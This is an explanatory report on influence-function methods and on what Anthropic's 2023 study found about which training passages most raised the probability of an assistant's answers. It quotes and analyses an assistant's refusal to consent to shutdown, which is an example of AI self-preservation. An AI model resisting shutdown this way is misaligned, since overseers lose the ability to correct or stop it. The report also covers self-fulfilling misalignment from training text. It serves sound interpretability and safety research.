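# Influence-function evidence that larger language models generalize from more abstract training text

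## What an influence function estimates

An influence function is a statistical estimate of how much one item of training data contributed to what a trained model does. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to four research models at the AI company Anthropic, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the training text that most influenced an answer was more abstract for larger models. One answer they traced was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For the smallest model, the twenty most influential passages shared short runs of words with the refusal but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. The largest model's top passages included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

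A reader might draw two claims from that result. The first is that as models grow, the training passages that most affect an answer resemble it less in wording and more in subject. The second is that larger models therefore more readily apply to themselves what they learned about AI systems in training. The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because a model could fit the first completely without showing this tendency.

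People who work on AI safety care about the claim about AI because of a possible feedback loop. Developers train models on internet text, which includes a lot of writing about machines that deceive or overpower people. The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that such writing may help produce the behavior it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this outcome self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when its aims or conduct depart from what its developers intended. Self-application is one way this could happen, in which a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training text because it treats those descriptions as being about itself.

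### The question behind the number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers set the parameters by having the model predict enormous amounts of text. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For one passage, it is the sum, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a well-predicted passage has a low loss. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of the loss.

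Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, for instance to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Grosse and colleagues computed influences only for four pretrained models, but many of the answers they studied came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They therefore treat their results as evidence about how a model became able to give an answer during pretraining, which is a separate question from why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

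The researchers call what they want to explain a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion, both fixed in advance. In the shutdown query, the prompt tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down, and the completion is its refusal, word for word. An influence function estimates how much the logarithm of the completion's probability, given the prompt, would have changed if the developers had added one more copy of some passage to the training set. Only the completion's tokens count toward this probability. This is a narrower question than what the model would have said instead, because the completion stays the same.

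The direct way to measure a passage's effect on a model is to add the passage to the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Each passage needs its own training run, so testing ten million passages would take ten million runs. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pretraining a model of that time in the millions of dollars. Influence functions, which statisticians developed long before language models existed, estimate the effect without retraining.

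The influence function came from robust statistics, which studies how far a result depends on a few odd data points or on slightly wrong assumptions. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, showed how to differentiate an estimator, such as an average, with respect to the weight on a data point. The derivative measures how fast the estimate moves as that point gets slightly more weight. For the ordinary average, a point's influence grows without limit as it moves away from the rest. The median has bounded influence, which is one reason to prefer it when the data contain gross errors. In the following years, statisticians used the idea as a diagnostic on small problems, sometimes with a couple of dozen data points.

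Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into deep learning and used it for a different purpose, tracing a prediction back to the training data. They also showed how to compute the estimate without writing out the enormous matrix in the classical formula. In one test, on a model that classifies handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the actual effects of removing images and retraining. In a harder test, on a small neural network that had not finished training, predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.86. These models were tiny by later standards. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest network anyone had applied influence functions to before their own work had 300 million parameters.

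### The formula

Write $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ for the $N$ passages in the training set and $\theta$ for all the model's parameters, stacked into one long list. $L(z, \theta)$ is the loss on passage $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the setting $\theta^*$ that makes the average loss as small as possible. Now take a passage $z_m$ and put it into the objective a second time, with an adjustable weight $\varepsilon$:

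$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \right]$$

The symbol $\arg\min$ means "the value of $\theta$ that minimizes". With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the original training problem. With $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the extra copy counts as much as any other passage, which is the counterfactual described earlier. With $\varepsilon = -1/N$, a passage already in the training data is removed. Using a weight turns a yes-or-no change into a smooth one, which has a slope.

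At a minimum every slope is zero. Writing $J(\theta)$ for the average loss and $\nabla$ for "the gradient of", the best parameters for any given $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

This has to remain true as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, so the rate of change of the left-hand side is zero as well. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

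$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the average loss at $\theta^*$, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. $H$ has one row and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. The expression on the right is the first-order change in the parameters, meaning how fast and in what direction they start to shift as the extra copy gains weight. Koh and Liang describe it as fitting a quadratic bowl to the average loss and taking one step to the bowl's new bottom.

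The gradient alone would shift the parameters in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on $z_m$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ adjusts that shift to account for the other training passages. It shrinks movement in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small shift there would make predictions on other passages much worse. Where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters can move far without raising the average loss much. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

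What remains is to get from the parameters to the query. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes is its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters change:

$$I_f(z_m) = \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The small $\top$ lays the query gradient on its side so that the product comes out as a single number. That number is the influence of $z_m$ on the query: minus the query gradient, times the inverse curvature matrix, times the passage's loss gradient. Multiplying by $1/N$ gives the estimated effect of one added copy. A positive score means that the passage makes the completion more probable. (In Koh and Liang's paper the signs run the other way, because they track the loss on a test example, which falls when the prediction improves.)

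An influence function gives a linear estimate, which a simple average can illustrate. Suppose a hundred measurements average 5 and somebody adds a new measurement of 25. If the loss is half the squared distance from $\theta$, the best $\theta$ is the average and the curvature is 1. The slope of the new measurement's loss at $\theta = 5$ is −20, so the influence is 20, and a weight of 1/100 predicts that the average will rise by 0.200. It actually rises by 0.198, because the true response to the added weight is slightly curved.

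Grosse and colleagues interpret each score they report as the effect of adding one copy of a training sequence. A score of 1 means that the log probability of the whole completion rises by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means that the probability rises by about 10 percent.

The query gradient and the curvature matrix do not depend on the passage, so researchers can combine them once per query and then need only one gradient and one multiplication for each passage. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. An approximation to it called EK-FAC made the 2023 study possible. The derivation also assumes that there is a single best $\theta^*$ and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network, so in practice the formula approximates a more local change in the trained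 model, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of full retraining.

### An example with two parameters

It is easy to lose sight of what the curvature matrix does, so consider a model with just two parameters. Let the curvature be 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

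Suppose the query gradient is (1, 3), so the completion's log probability is three times as sensitive to the second parameter as to the first. Passage A has the loss gradient (−2, −1) and passage B has (−6, 0). Increasing the first parameter would lower the loss on both passages, much more on B, while increasing the second would lower the loss only on A.

For passage A, the parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}(-2, -1) = (0.5,\ 1)$, and the influence on the query is $1 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1 = 3.5$. For passage B, the shift is $(1.5,\ 0)$ and the influence is $1 \times 1.5 + 3 \times 0 = 1.5$. Without the curvature, the negative dot product of the gradients would give $2 + 3 = 5$ for A and $6 + 0 = 6$ for B.

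| | Loss gradient | Parameter shift | Score with curvature | Score without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | (−2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Passage B | (−6, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 6 |

A now ranks above B. B pushes hard only on the parameter that the rest of the training set holds firmly in place, and the completion barely depends on that parameter. A pushes gently, but on a parameter that is free to move and affects the completion more. If the training set had 1,000 passages, one extra copy of A would raise the completion's log probability by about 0.0035, which means raising its probability by about a third of one percent.

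Real curvature matrices are not diagonal like this one, because parameters in a network interact, but the same reversal occurs in practice. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it recognize a particular 7. Without the curvature term, every 7 in the training set appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. The model treated them as so different from the test image that training on them lowered its predicted probability that the image was a 7. The curvature term therefore matters for a study that relies on reading the top-ranked passages, because it can change which passages those are.

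### Surface overlap and thematic relation

After the passages are ranked, someone has to identify what they have in common with the query. The two kinds of resemblance that matter are surface overlap and thematic relation. Surface overlap is shared words or short phrases, whatever the passage is about. Thematic relation is a shared subject, situation or kind of reasoning, with or without shared wording.

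Two invented training passages illustrate the difference. The completion in the shutdown query contains the words "continue existing". The first passage reads, "The council will continue existing bus services until the end of March." The second reads, "The old keeper begged the harbor board for one more winter at the lighthouse. He could not bear to think of the lamp going dark." The bus notice repeats two of the completion's words in the same order, but its grammar is different and its meaning is unrelated. The lighthouse passage shares no phrase with the query, yet it describes much the same predicament. Many real passages would show both resemblances, such as a story in which a robot says that it wants to continue existing. Those passages are the least informative, because either resemblance could account for a high score.

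A passage scores high only when training on it changes parameters that the completion depends on. If the bus notice scores high, then learning to predict "existing" after "continue" in municipal prose also helps the model predict it in a plea for survival, which points to a habit about word sequences, regardless of subject. If the lighthouse passage scores high, shared phrases can't be the explanation. Some of the same parameters must help predict both texts, and a natural candidate is an internal representation of something like wanting to carry on when others have decided on an ending. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of the study, similarly explains that if a model spliced its answers together from training text, its influential passages should express nearly identical thoughts, while matches in theme would be a sign of higher-level concepts.

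Koh and Liang had earlier used this reasoning in image recognition, comparing two classifiers that both correctly labeled the same photograph as a fish and not a dog. One was an older type of model that worked on raw pixels. Its influential training images were those that matched the photograph pixel by pixel, and images that differed greatly in their pixels had almost no influence. The other used a large pretrained network, and its influential images had much less to do with pixel distance. The most helpful ones showed the distinctive features of clownfish, and some pictures of dogs helped as well. The two models had reached the same answer in different ways, which nobody could have known from the answer alone.

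Inferring a shared concept from a thematic match is less secure than it may sound. Two passages can share a tone, a first-person voice or a dialogue layout, and any of these might contribute to the score even if the passages have no underlying idea in common. The formula also doesn't label what the passages share. A human reader decides that a lighthouse keeper and an AI assistant have something in common, and people are good at finding a common thread in any ten passages.

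### What self-application would add

Even if the thematic matches are real, and a large model's refusal to be shut down does draw on stories about computers with feelings, the model may not take those stories to be about itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls the knowledge that a fact is about oneself self-locating knowledge, and illustrates it with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Berglund and colleagues judged that pretrained models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, lacked self-locating knowledge that they were language models.

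"Taken out of context" cites the 2023 influence-function study as evidence that larger models have a more sophisticated ability to use training documents that the prompt does not mention and that bear on it only in a non-obvious way. A model would need this ability to apply a document to itself, but it would also have to recognize that the document describes it. The paper's experiments trained models on statements about fictitious chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German", then tested whether the models replied in German when a prompt asked for Pangolin's response. The prompt identified the chatbot by name or by a description, such as the company that made it, so a model could succeed by knowing how Pangolin behaves without concluding that it was Pangolin.

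Grosse and colleagues favor this more modest kind of explanation. They read the assistant's refusal as imitation. The training text contains many examples and descriptions of how AI characters talk when someone threatens to switch them off, and the model continues the dialogue accordingly, much as it might write lines for a pirate. The behavior could still be harmful. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) pointed out that whatever a model writes affects what it writes next, so a written wish to avoid shutdown could shape actions much later in a chain of reasoning.

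An influence score cannot distinguish imitation from self-application, because a story about a computer would make the refusal more likely in either case. The story about the man in the desert is more informative because it contains no AI, so its high rank cannot come from the model applying a description of AI systems to itself. If the score is right, it is evidence of abstraction from one creature's wish to survive to another's, but it doesn't bear on whether the model applies descriptions of AI systems to itself.

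## How the 2023 study searched the training text at four model sizes

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had built them for research, separately from the models behind its commercial assistant, Claude. They belong to a series pretrained on 850 billion tokens, according to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022).

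For most queries, the researchers scored at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each, or roughly 400 words of English. Ten million passages contain about 5 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the 850 billion in the training set. If the passages were drawn at random, the chance that they included the most influential one in the training set is about 1 in 170. The ranked lists therefore show the highest-scoring passages in a sample, and Grosse and colleagues thought it likely that they had missed passages with higher scores.

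The researchers also computed influence only through the models' multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers and treated everything else as fixed. All four models are transformers, networks that alternate MLP layers with attention layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers then process each token separately. The researchers chose the MLP layers because they hold most of the parameters and because earlier work had located factual knowledge there. If a passage affects an answer by changing how the model connects distant words, the score probably misses some of that effect.

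### Making the curvature matrix affordable

The influence formula multiplies the query gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. Researchers had usually approximated that product with an iterative method called LiSSA. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the procedure has to run again for every query. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with a compact approximation that researchers fit once per model. It is so fast that Grosse's team first thought of it as a naive baseline, he recalled in his talk.

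The true curvature matrix of a half-trained network can have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the influence formula hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the closely related Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which has no negative curvature. To estimate it, they ran the model on training passages, sampled tokens from its predictions, and computed gradients as though the sampled tokens were the correct ones. Each entry of $G$ is the average product of two parameters' gradients, so it measures how strongly those gradients vary together.

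The study then dropped every entry that links parameters in different layers, which leaves one block for each layer. These blocks are still far too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

**Two small matrices.** The next step comes from Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, who developed it to make training faster. For one token, the gradient of a weight is the product of two numbers: the activity $a$ at the weight's input, and the slope $s$ of the log probability with respect to the weight's output. If activities and slopes are statistically independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages:

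$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[ss^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. $A$ and $S$ are the uncentered covariance matrices of the layer's inputs and output slopes, respectively, meaning they are computed without subtracting the means. In the example, $A$ has 1 million entries and $S$ has 16 million, so 17 million numbers replace 16 trillion. Inverting the product only requires inverting $A$ and $S$.

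**Refitting the eigenvalues.** A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks. The amount of stretch along each one is its eigenvalue. Combining the eigenvectors of $A$ with those of $S$ gives a set of directions for the whole block, called its eigenbasis. The approximate block is diagonal in that basis, like the two-parameter matrix in the earlier example. The 2015 method makes each diagonal value the product of one eigenvalue from $A$ and one from $S$. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, kept the directions but measured each value as the average squared gradient along its direction.

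To see why refitting helps, suppose a layer has a single weight, and the activity and slope are both 2 for half of all tokens and both 0 for the other half. The average squared activity and the average squared slope are each 2, so the older approximation multiplies them to get a curvature of 4. The true average of the squared gradient is 8, because the activity and slope are large for the same tokens. Refitting recovers the 8. George and colleagues proved that the refitted matrix is always at least as close to the true block as the older approximation, though they warned that this does not guarantee a better result after inversion.

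Refitting the eigenvalues also helps with long passages. The gradients of all 512 tokens in a passage add up, and the curvature depends on how similar they are. If they were identical, it would be 512 times larger than if they were independent. Grosse and colleagues expected the similarity to vary by direction, because grammatical roles change from token to token while topics persist across a passage. They computed the directions by treating tokens as independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the gradients of whole passages.

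**Damping and inversion.** Some directions are almost flat, and dividing by a curvature near zero would let them swamp the score. The researchers therefore added a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, equal to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. Writing $Q$ for the matrix of shared directions, $\Lambda$ for the refitted eigenvalues and $v$ for the query gradient in one layer, the whole inversion becomes

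$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^\top v.$$

Read from right to left, the formula expresses the query gradient in the shared directions, divides each coordinate by its damped eigenvalue, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Because $Q$ is a Kronecker product, the calculation requires only multiplications by small matrices.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, even the small matrices $A$ and $S$ took too much memory, so the researchers split each into two blocks and ignored the links between the two blocks. The same split only slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC on the smallest model, but the largest model's scores still come from a somewhat coarser approximation than the others.

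*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still used EK-FAC, applying it to MLP layers as a practical compromise between computation and accuracy. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that running EK-FAC twice with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

### Sharing the cost between queries

With EK-FAC, the inversion took little compute, and most of the remaining computation was calculating a separate gradient for each training passage. Doing this for the entire training set would take about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a researcher who handled queries one at a time would have to repeat it for each query.

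The gradient of a training passage does not depend on the query, so Grosse and colleagues could compute it once, multiply it by the stored vectors for many queries, and discard it. They called this query batching. But each query's vector is about as large as the part of the model under study, so only a handful would fit in memory, and reading them from disk would have been slower than recomputing them.

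They solved this by compressing the queries. Within each layer, a query's vector can be arranged as a matrix with the same shape as the layer's weight matrix. The researchers replaced the query's matrix with a rank-32 approximation, which is a sum of 32 simple pieces. Each piece needs only one number per input and one per output, so for the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, storage falls from 4 million numbers to 160,000. On the 52-billion-parameter model, compressed and uncompressed scores for the shutdown query were almost the same. According to the paper, hundreds of queries fit in memory, while Grosse spoke of batches of about 50.

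### Filtered and unfiltered searches

To reduce the computation, the team first tried examining only promising passages. They picked these with TF-IDF, an old search-engine technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In their variant, repeating a word doesn't raise a passage's score. In a collection of a million documents, sharing a token that appears in 100 of them adds about 9.2 to the score, while sharing one that appears in half of them adds about 0.7. The researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages and computed influence only for those.

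Filtering by shared rare words is a bad way to look for thematic relations. The passage about the lighthouse keeper who begs for one more winter would probably never reach the influence calculation, because it shares so few rare words with the shutdown query. A list drawn from the filtered set would show surface overlap whatever the model had learned. The filter also picks different candidates for each query, so a difference between two lists could come from the filter rather than the model. In his talk, Grosse called the approach "unworkable" because of this bias.

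The main results instead come from unfiltered scans, which search randomly drawn passages without preselecting them for shared words. The researchers still used TF-IDF to decide how large the scans had to be. For each query, they estimated how many random passages they would need before ten of them scored at least as high as the ten best filtered ones. Most queries needed about 5 million, and the researchers doubled that to be safe. The scans therefore found passages as influential as those a word search would find, but the estimate doesn't show how they compare with the best passages in the 99.4 percent of the training text that wasn't scanned.

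The study uses several different pools of passages, and the distinction is easy to lose when reading its examples:

| Analysis | Passages searched |
|---|---|
| Top passages at each model size | At least 10 million, unfiltered |
| Shape of the distribution of scores | About 5 million, unfiltered |
| Search for answers copied from training text | Mainly the 10,000 best word matches per query |
| Check that famous quotations lead back to their source | Unfiltered scan |
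| EK-FAC compared with plain gradient products, smallest model | 100,000, unfiltered |

The comparison between model sizes thus rests, as it should, on the unfiltered scans. One of the passages most often reproduced from the study, a comic monologue in which the body parts of a chronically ill person argue with one another, comes instead from the word-matched passages, where it was the top result for the shutdown query on the largest model. Word matching favors passages with shared words, which helps when checking for copying, since a copied sentence would share many words with its source.

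### Passages with influence in only a few tokens

A passage's score is a sum over its tokens, so the researchers could see where in the passage the influence lay. They noticed that when nearly all of it sat in a few tokens, the passage often looked irrelevant to the query. They introduced a sparsity filter to set such passages aside. If $t$ is the list of a passage's token scores, the filter computes

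$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert_2}{\lVert t \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}{\sum_i |t_i|}$$

and marks the passage as spurious when the ratio is above 2/3. With all the influence in one token, the ratio is 1. Two equal tokens give 0.71 and three give 0.58, while 512 equal tokens give 0.04. In effect, the rule removes passages in which one or two tokens do almost all the work.

Grosse and colleagues did not know whether the discarded passages reflected errors in the method or real patterns of influence. A few may reflect real influence because, as the researchers pointed out, a network might gather information from a whole passage into one token, such as a punctuation mark. A passage could then get its score from a single comma even though its full meaning mattered.

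The filter may also make the lists look more thematic, because it is likely to remove passages that score through one shared word, which are very clear cases of surface overlap. The researchers applied the same threshold at every size, so this cannot by itself produce a difference between small and large models. It could widen or narrow a difference if the sizes differ in how many such passages they have.

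The researchers also selected which passages to print as examples. For a school arithmetic problem, they skipped five of the smallest model's passages because they only repeated stray tokens, and showed the largest model's second-ranked passage. For a piece of computer code, they showed the largest model's third-ranked passage. They disclosed these choices and printed the skipped passages, or examples of them, in an appendix. The full ranked lists are still better evidence than the single passages in the main figures.

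### How large the scores are

A passage with a score of 1 raises the log probability of the whole completion by 1, which is a slight gain when spread over the 58 words of the shutdown refusal. Across eight queries that the researchers plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, so no single passage came close to accounting for an answer.

Scores can be far higher on the smallest model than on the largest. For a problem about a babysitter's wages, the top passage on the largest model scored 0.375, while a passage about a German politician scored 9.9 on the smallest. Taken literally, a score of 9.9 means that one more copy of the passage would make the worked solution about 20,000 times more probable, which is hard to believe. One possible reason for the gap is that the small model gives the solution such a low initial probability that there is much more room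 to raise it. Another is error in the estimate. In either case, scores from models of different sizes can't be compared directly, and the order of passages within each model is safer evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) cautions that even within one model, a passage may rank high because of some feature other than the one a reader has in mind.

Grosse and colleagues fitted a power law to the scores of the top 500 of about 5 million passages. Under a power law, each doubling of the score cuts the number of passages above it by the same factor, so very high scores are rare but have no fixed maximum. A statistical test rejected the fit for two of the eight queries. For the shutdown query, the fitted curve has a tail so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite. If that curve also held for the unscanned text, the most influential passage in the training set would probably score several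 times higher than the best one found in the scan.

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. According to Anthropic's summary, a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, which fits the top of that range better than the bottom. The true concentration may be higher because the calculation leaves out negative scores. If many passages make the answer more or less likely roughly at random, adding only the positive scores overstates what ordinary passages contribute.

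In a scan of 10 million passages, the top 1 percent is 100,000 passages, and a top-ten list shows only ten of them. Those ten have disproportionate influence, but Grosse and colleagues stressed that each passage contributes little and that a great many contribute to every answer. Even if the list is full of lonely computers and dying travelers, most of the refusal's probability could come from unremarkable text that taught the model how people decline requests politely. The lists can show which passages help most per copy and whether those passages change with model size.

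### Answers from a larger, fine-tuned assistant

The shutdown refusal came from the larger, fine-tuned assistant, not from any of the four models studied. Grosse identified this assistant in his talk as an early prototype of Claude. Many of the other queries also came from it, including those in which the assistant talks about its goals or plans to make paperclips. The researchers chose smaller models to reduce the computation required. They said they were not sure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant, because influence patterns changed so much with model size.

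At every model size, the researchers scored the same refusal, which a much more capable system had written. The results for the 810-million-parameter model therefore identify the passages that would make it more likely to produce that refusal, rather than explain an answer it gave. The model might never have produced anything similar on its own.

This allows another reading of the main finding. Someone who speaks no Finnish would recite a Finnish sentence a little better after hearing the same syllables in another sentence, whatever that sentence was about. A small model may treat a fluent paragraph about the wish to go on learning in a similar way. If it cannot represent what the paragraph means, training can only improve its prediction of word sequences, and the training passages that influence it most will be those that share wording with the paragraph. The same model might draw on themes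 when it predicts simpler text. On this reading, the difference between model sizes is real but partly reflects how far each model is from being able to write such a paragraph.

Scoring the same completion with every model also keeps differences between replies from affecting the comparison. If each model had written its own reply, the small model's would presumably have been cruder, and that alone might have made its influential passages cruder. However, the smaller models would probably not have generated the completion used for scoring.

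## Ranked passages for the shutdown answer and other answers about AI

In the shutdown query, the assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and refuses. It calls the shutdown unfortunate news and says it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". It says it enjoys living and would like to go on for as long as possible. It also says it understands that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment", but still does not want to be shut down.

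Grosse and colleagues printed the ten most influential passages for this reply on the smallest model and the ten on the largest. They printed no lists for the two middle sizes, so the lists don't show how the passages changed in between.

### The smallest model's list

None of the ten passages on the list for the 810-million-parameter model features an AI system. The first is a history of the Episcopal Church after the American Revolution, and the second is a news report on a failing Israeli coalition. The next four are a book on stock trading, an article on automation and jobs, spam comments about cannabis oil, and a profile of a woman who works in technology. The last four are a transcript in which a being called Tom explains the purpose of souls, a report on arsenic in Bangladeshi wells, a polemic about NATO, and another about the US Senate.

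Nine of the ten passages contain the word "existing". Three have the exact phrase "continue existing", applied to a coalition, stock market colleges and jobs. The exception is the spam, which contains "as long as" and "I understand", both of which also appear in the refusal. According to Grosse and colleagues, passages with "continue existing" or "as long as" appeared throughout the top 100.

The passages share slightly more than the word "existing". In everyday writing the word is usually an adjective, as in "existing customers", but in all nine passages it is a verb. In one, colonial churches had grown accustomed to existing under their own authority, and in another, arsenic spent tens of thousands of years "existing quietly underground". The small model seems to draw on whatever helps it predict "existing" as a verb, mostly regardless of what is said to exist.

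Four of the passages are about whether an institution will go on: a government is about to fall, an alliance outlives its mandate, a church loses its bishops, and some colleges want to stay in business. The shared words partly explain this theme, since people tend to write "continue existing" when something's existence is in doubt. The arsenic and spam passages don't fit the theme at all. Within each passage, the influence was typically on the words shared with the refusal.

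Another result from the same small model shows how easily a shared theme can mislead. In a separate search of only 100,000 passages, the top result for the shutdown query was a talk about the 300 Spartans, who marched to a battle from which they knew they would not return. The talk's theme closely matches a refusal to be shut down, but Grosse and colleagues instead pointed to the phrase "as long as possible", which appears in both texts. If the talk had topped the largest model's list, many readers would have taken it as a sign of abstraction.

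### The largest model's list

The list for the 52-billion-parameter model looks very different. The researchers did not sort it by subject, so the labels below are this report's own, and another reader might assign some differently. "AI" means a machine speaks or acts as a character, and "survival" means the passage is mainly about whether someone will live.

| Rank | Passage | Subject | Closest shared wording |
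|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal, a spaceship's computer, counts down to ignition | AI | "I enjoy" |
| 2 | A man dying of thirst in a desert watches a snake | Survival | None apparent |
| 3 | A triangle, a square and a circle discuss one-dimensional beings | Neither | None apparent |
| 4 | A polemic attacks a US intelligence estimate on jihadists | Neither | "on the continuation of" |
| 5 | A script lists stock replies for a chatbot | AI | "I do not" |
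| 6 | An alien tells a human that humanity's survival is undecided | Survival | "continue existing" |
| 7 | A household AI refuses to unlock its owner's front door | AI | None apparent |
| 8 | A car dealer finds that a buyer's payment is worthless | Neither | None apparent |
| 9 | People in an online thread question a machine from space | AI | "would like to" |
| 10 | An essay argues that nobody must give up the use of their body | Neither | "do not consent" |

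Four of the ten passages concern AI, two concern survival and four concern neither. None of the ten on the smallest model's list concerns AI, and in none is a person's or machine's life at stake in the way it is in the desert passage.

The four AI passages are strong evidence that the difference is real, because talking machines are a rare subject. Even if one web passage in a hundred featured a talking machine, which is probably an overestimate, a random draw of ten passages would include four or more of them only about twice in a million tries. Shared phrases can't explain the four passages either. "I enjoy", "I do not" and "would like to" are far too common to put a passage at the top of ten million, and the passage about the household AI shares no notable phrase with the refusal.

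Three of the ten passages still share a distinctive phrase with the refusal. The alien's question is whether to allow humans to "continue existing", the phrase that dominates the small model's list. The polemic quotes an official sentence about the jihadists' "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, which is close to the assistant's remark about depending on the continuation of the experiment. Nothing else in the polemic is relevant to the query. The essay on bodily consent says "do not consent", but it is also about the right to refuse when somebody asks for something only you can give, and the shutdown prompt asks for consent. Counting the essay as thematic would bring the thematic matches to seven out of ten.

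The published descriptions fit only some of the ten printed passages. Grosse and colleagues write that the largest model's influential passages "largely consist of science fiction" in which an AI behaves in a humanlike way. Three of the ten fit that description: the passages about Hal, the household AI and the machine from space. Grosse and colleagues may have been describing more of the ranking than they printed. Anthropic mentions survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs, which fits about half of the ten if one counts the chatbot script.

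That script is an odd match for the refusal. It answers questions about whether the bot hates, worries or feels afraid, and nearly all of the answers deny it. The bot says it has "no fear", cannot take offense and has not yet learned anger, whereas the assistant in the query says it enjoys living. If the large model had learned only that machines have feelings, this passage should make the refusal less likely. Its high rank suggests that the model draws on something broader, such as how a machine talks when asked about its inner life. Both texts also use flat first-person denials, such as the assistant's "I do not consent" and the bot's "I do not worry".

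The top-ranked scene is from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Hal says he enjoys working with human beings and is sorry the crew cannot stay, and he asks for their reasons. Curnow, an engineer, keeps his hand near a cutoff switch. He comes to believe that Hal is lonely, then wonders whether Hal is only mimicking a crew member's personality. The paper describes Hal as pleading with the crew to stay. That wording is rather strong, because Hal asks politely and continues the countdown. Grosse was more careful in his talk, where he said that Hal is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this scene and emphasized Hal's humanlike loneliness.

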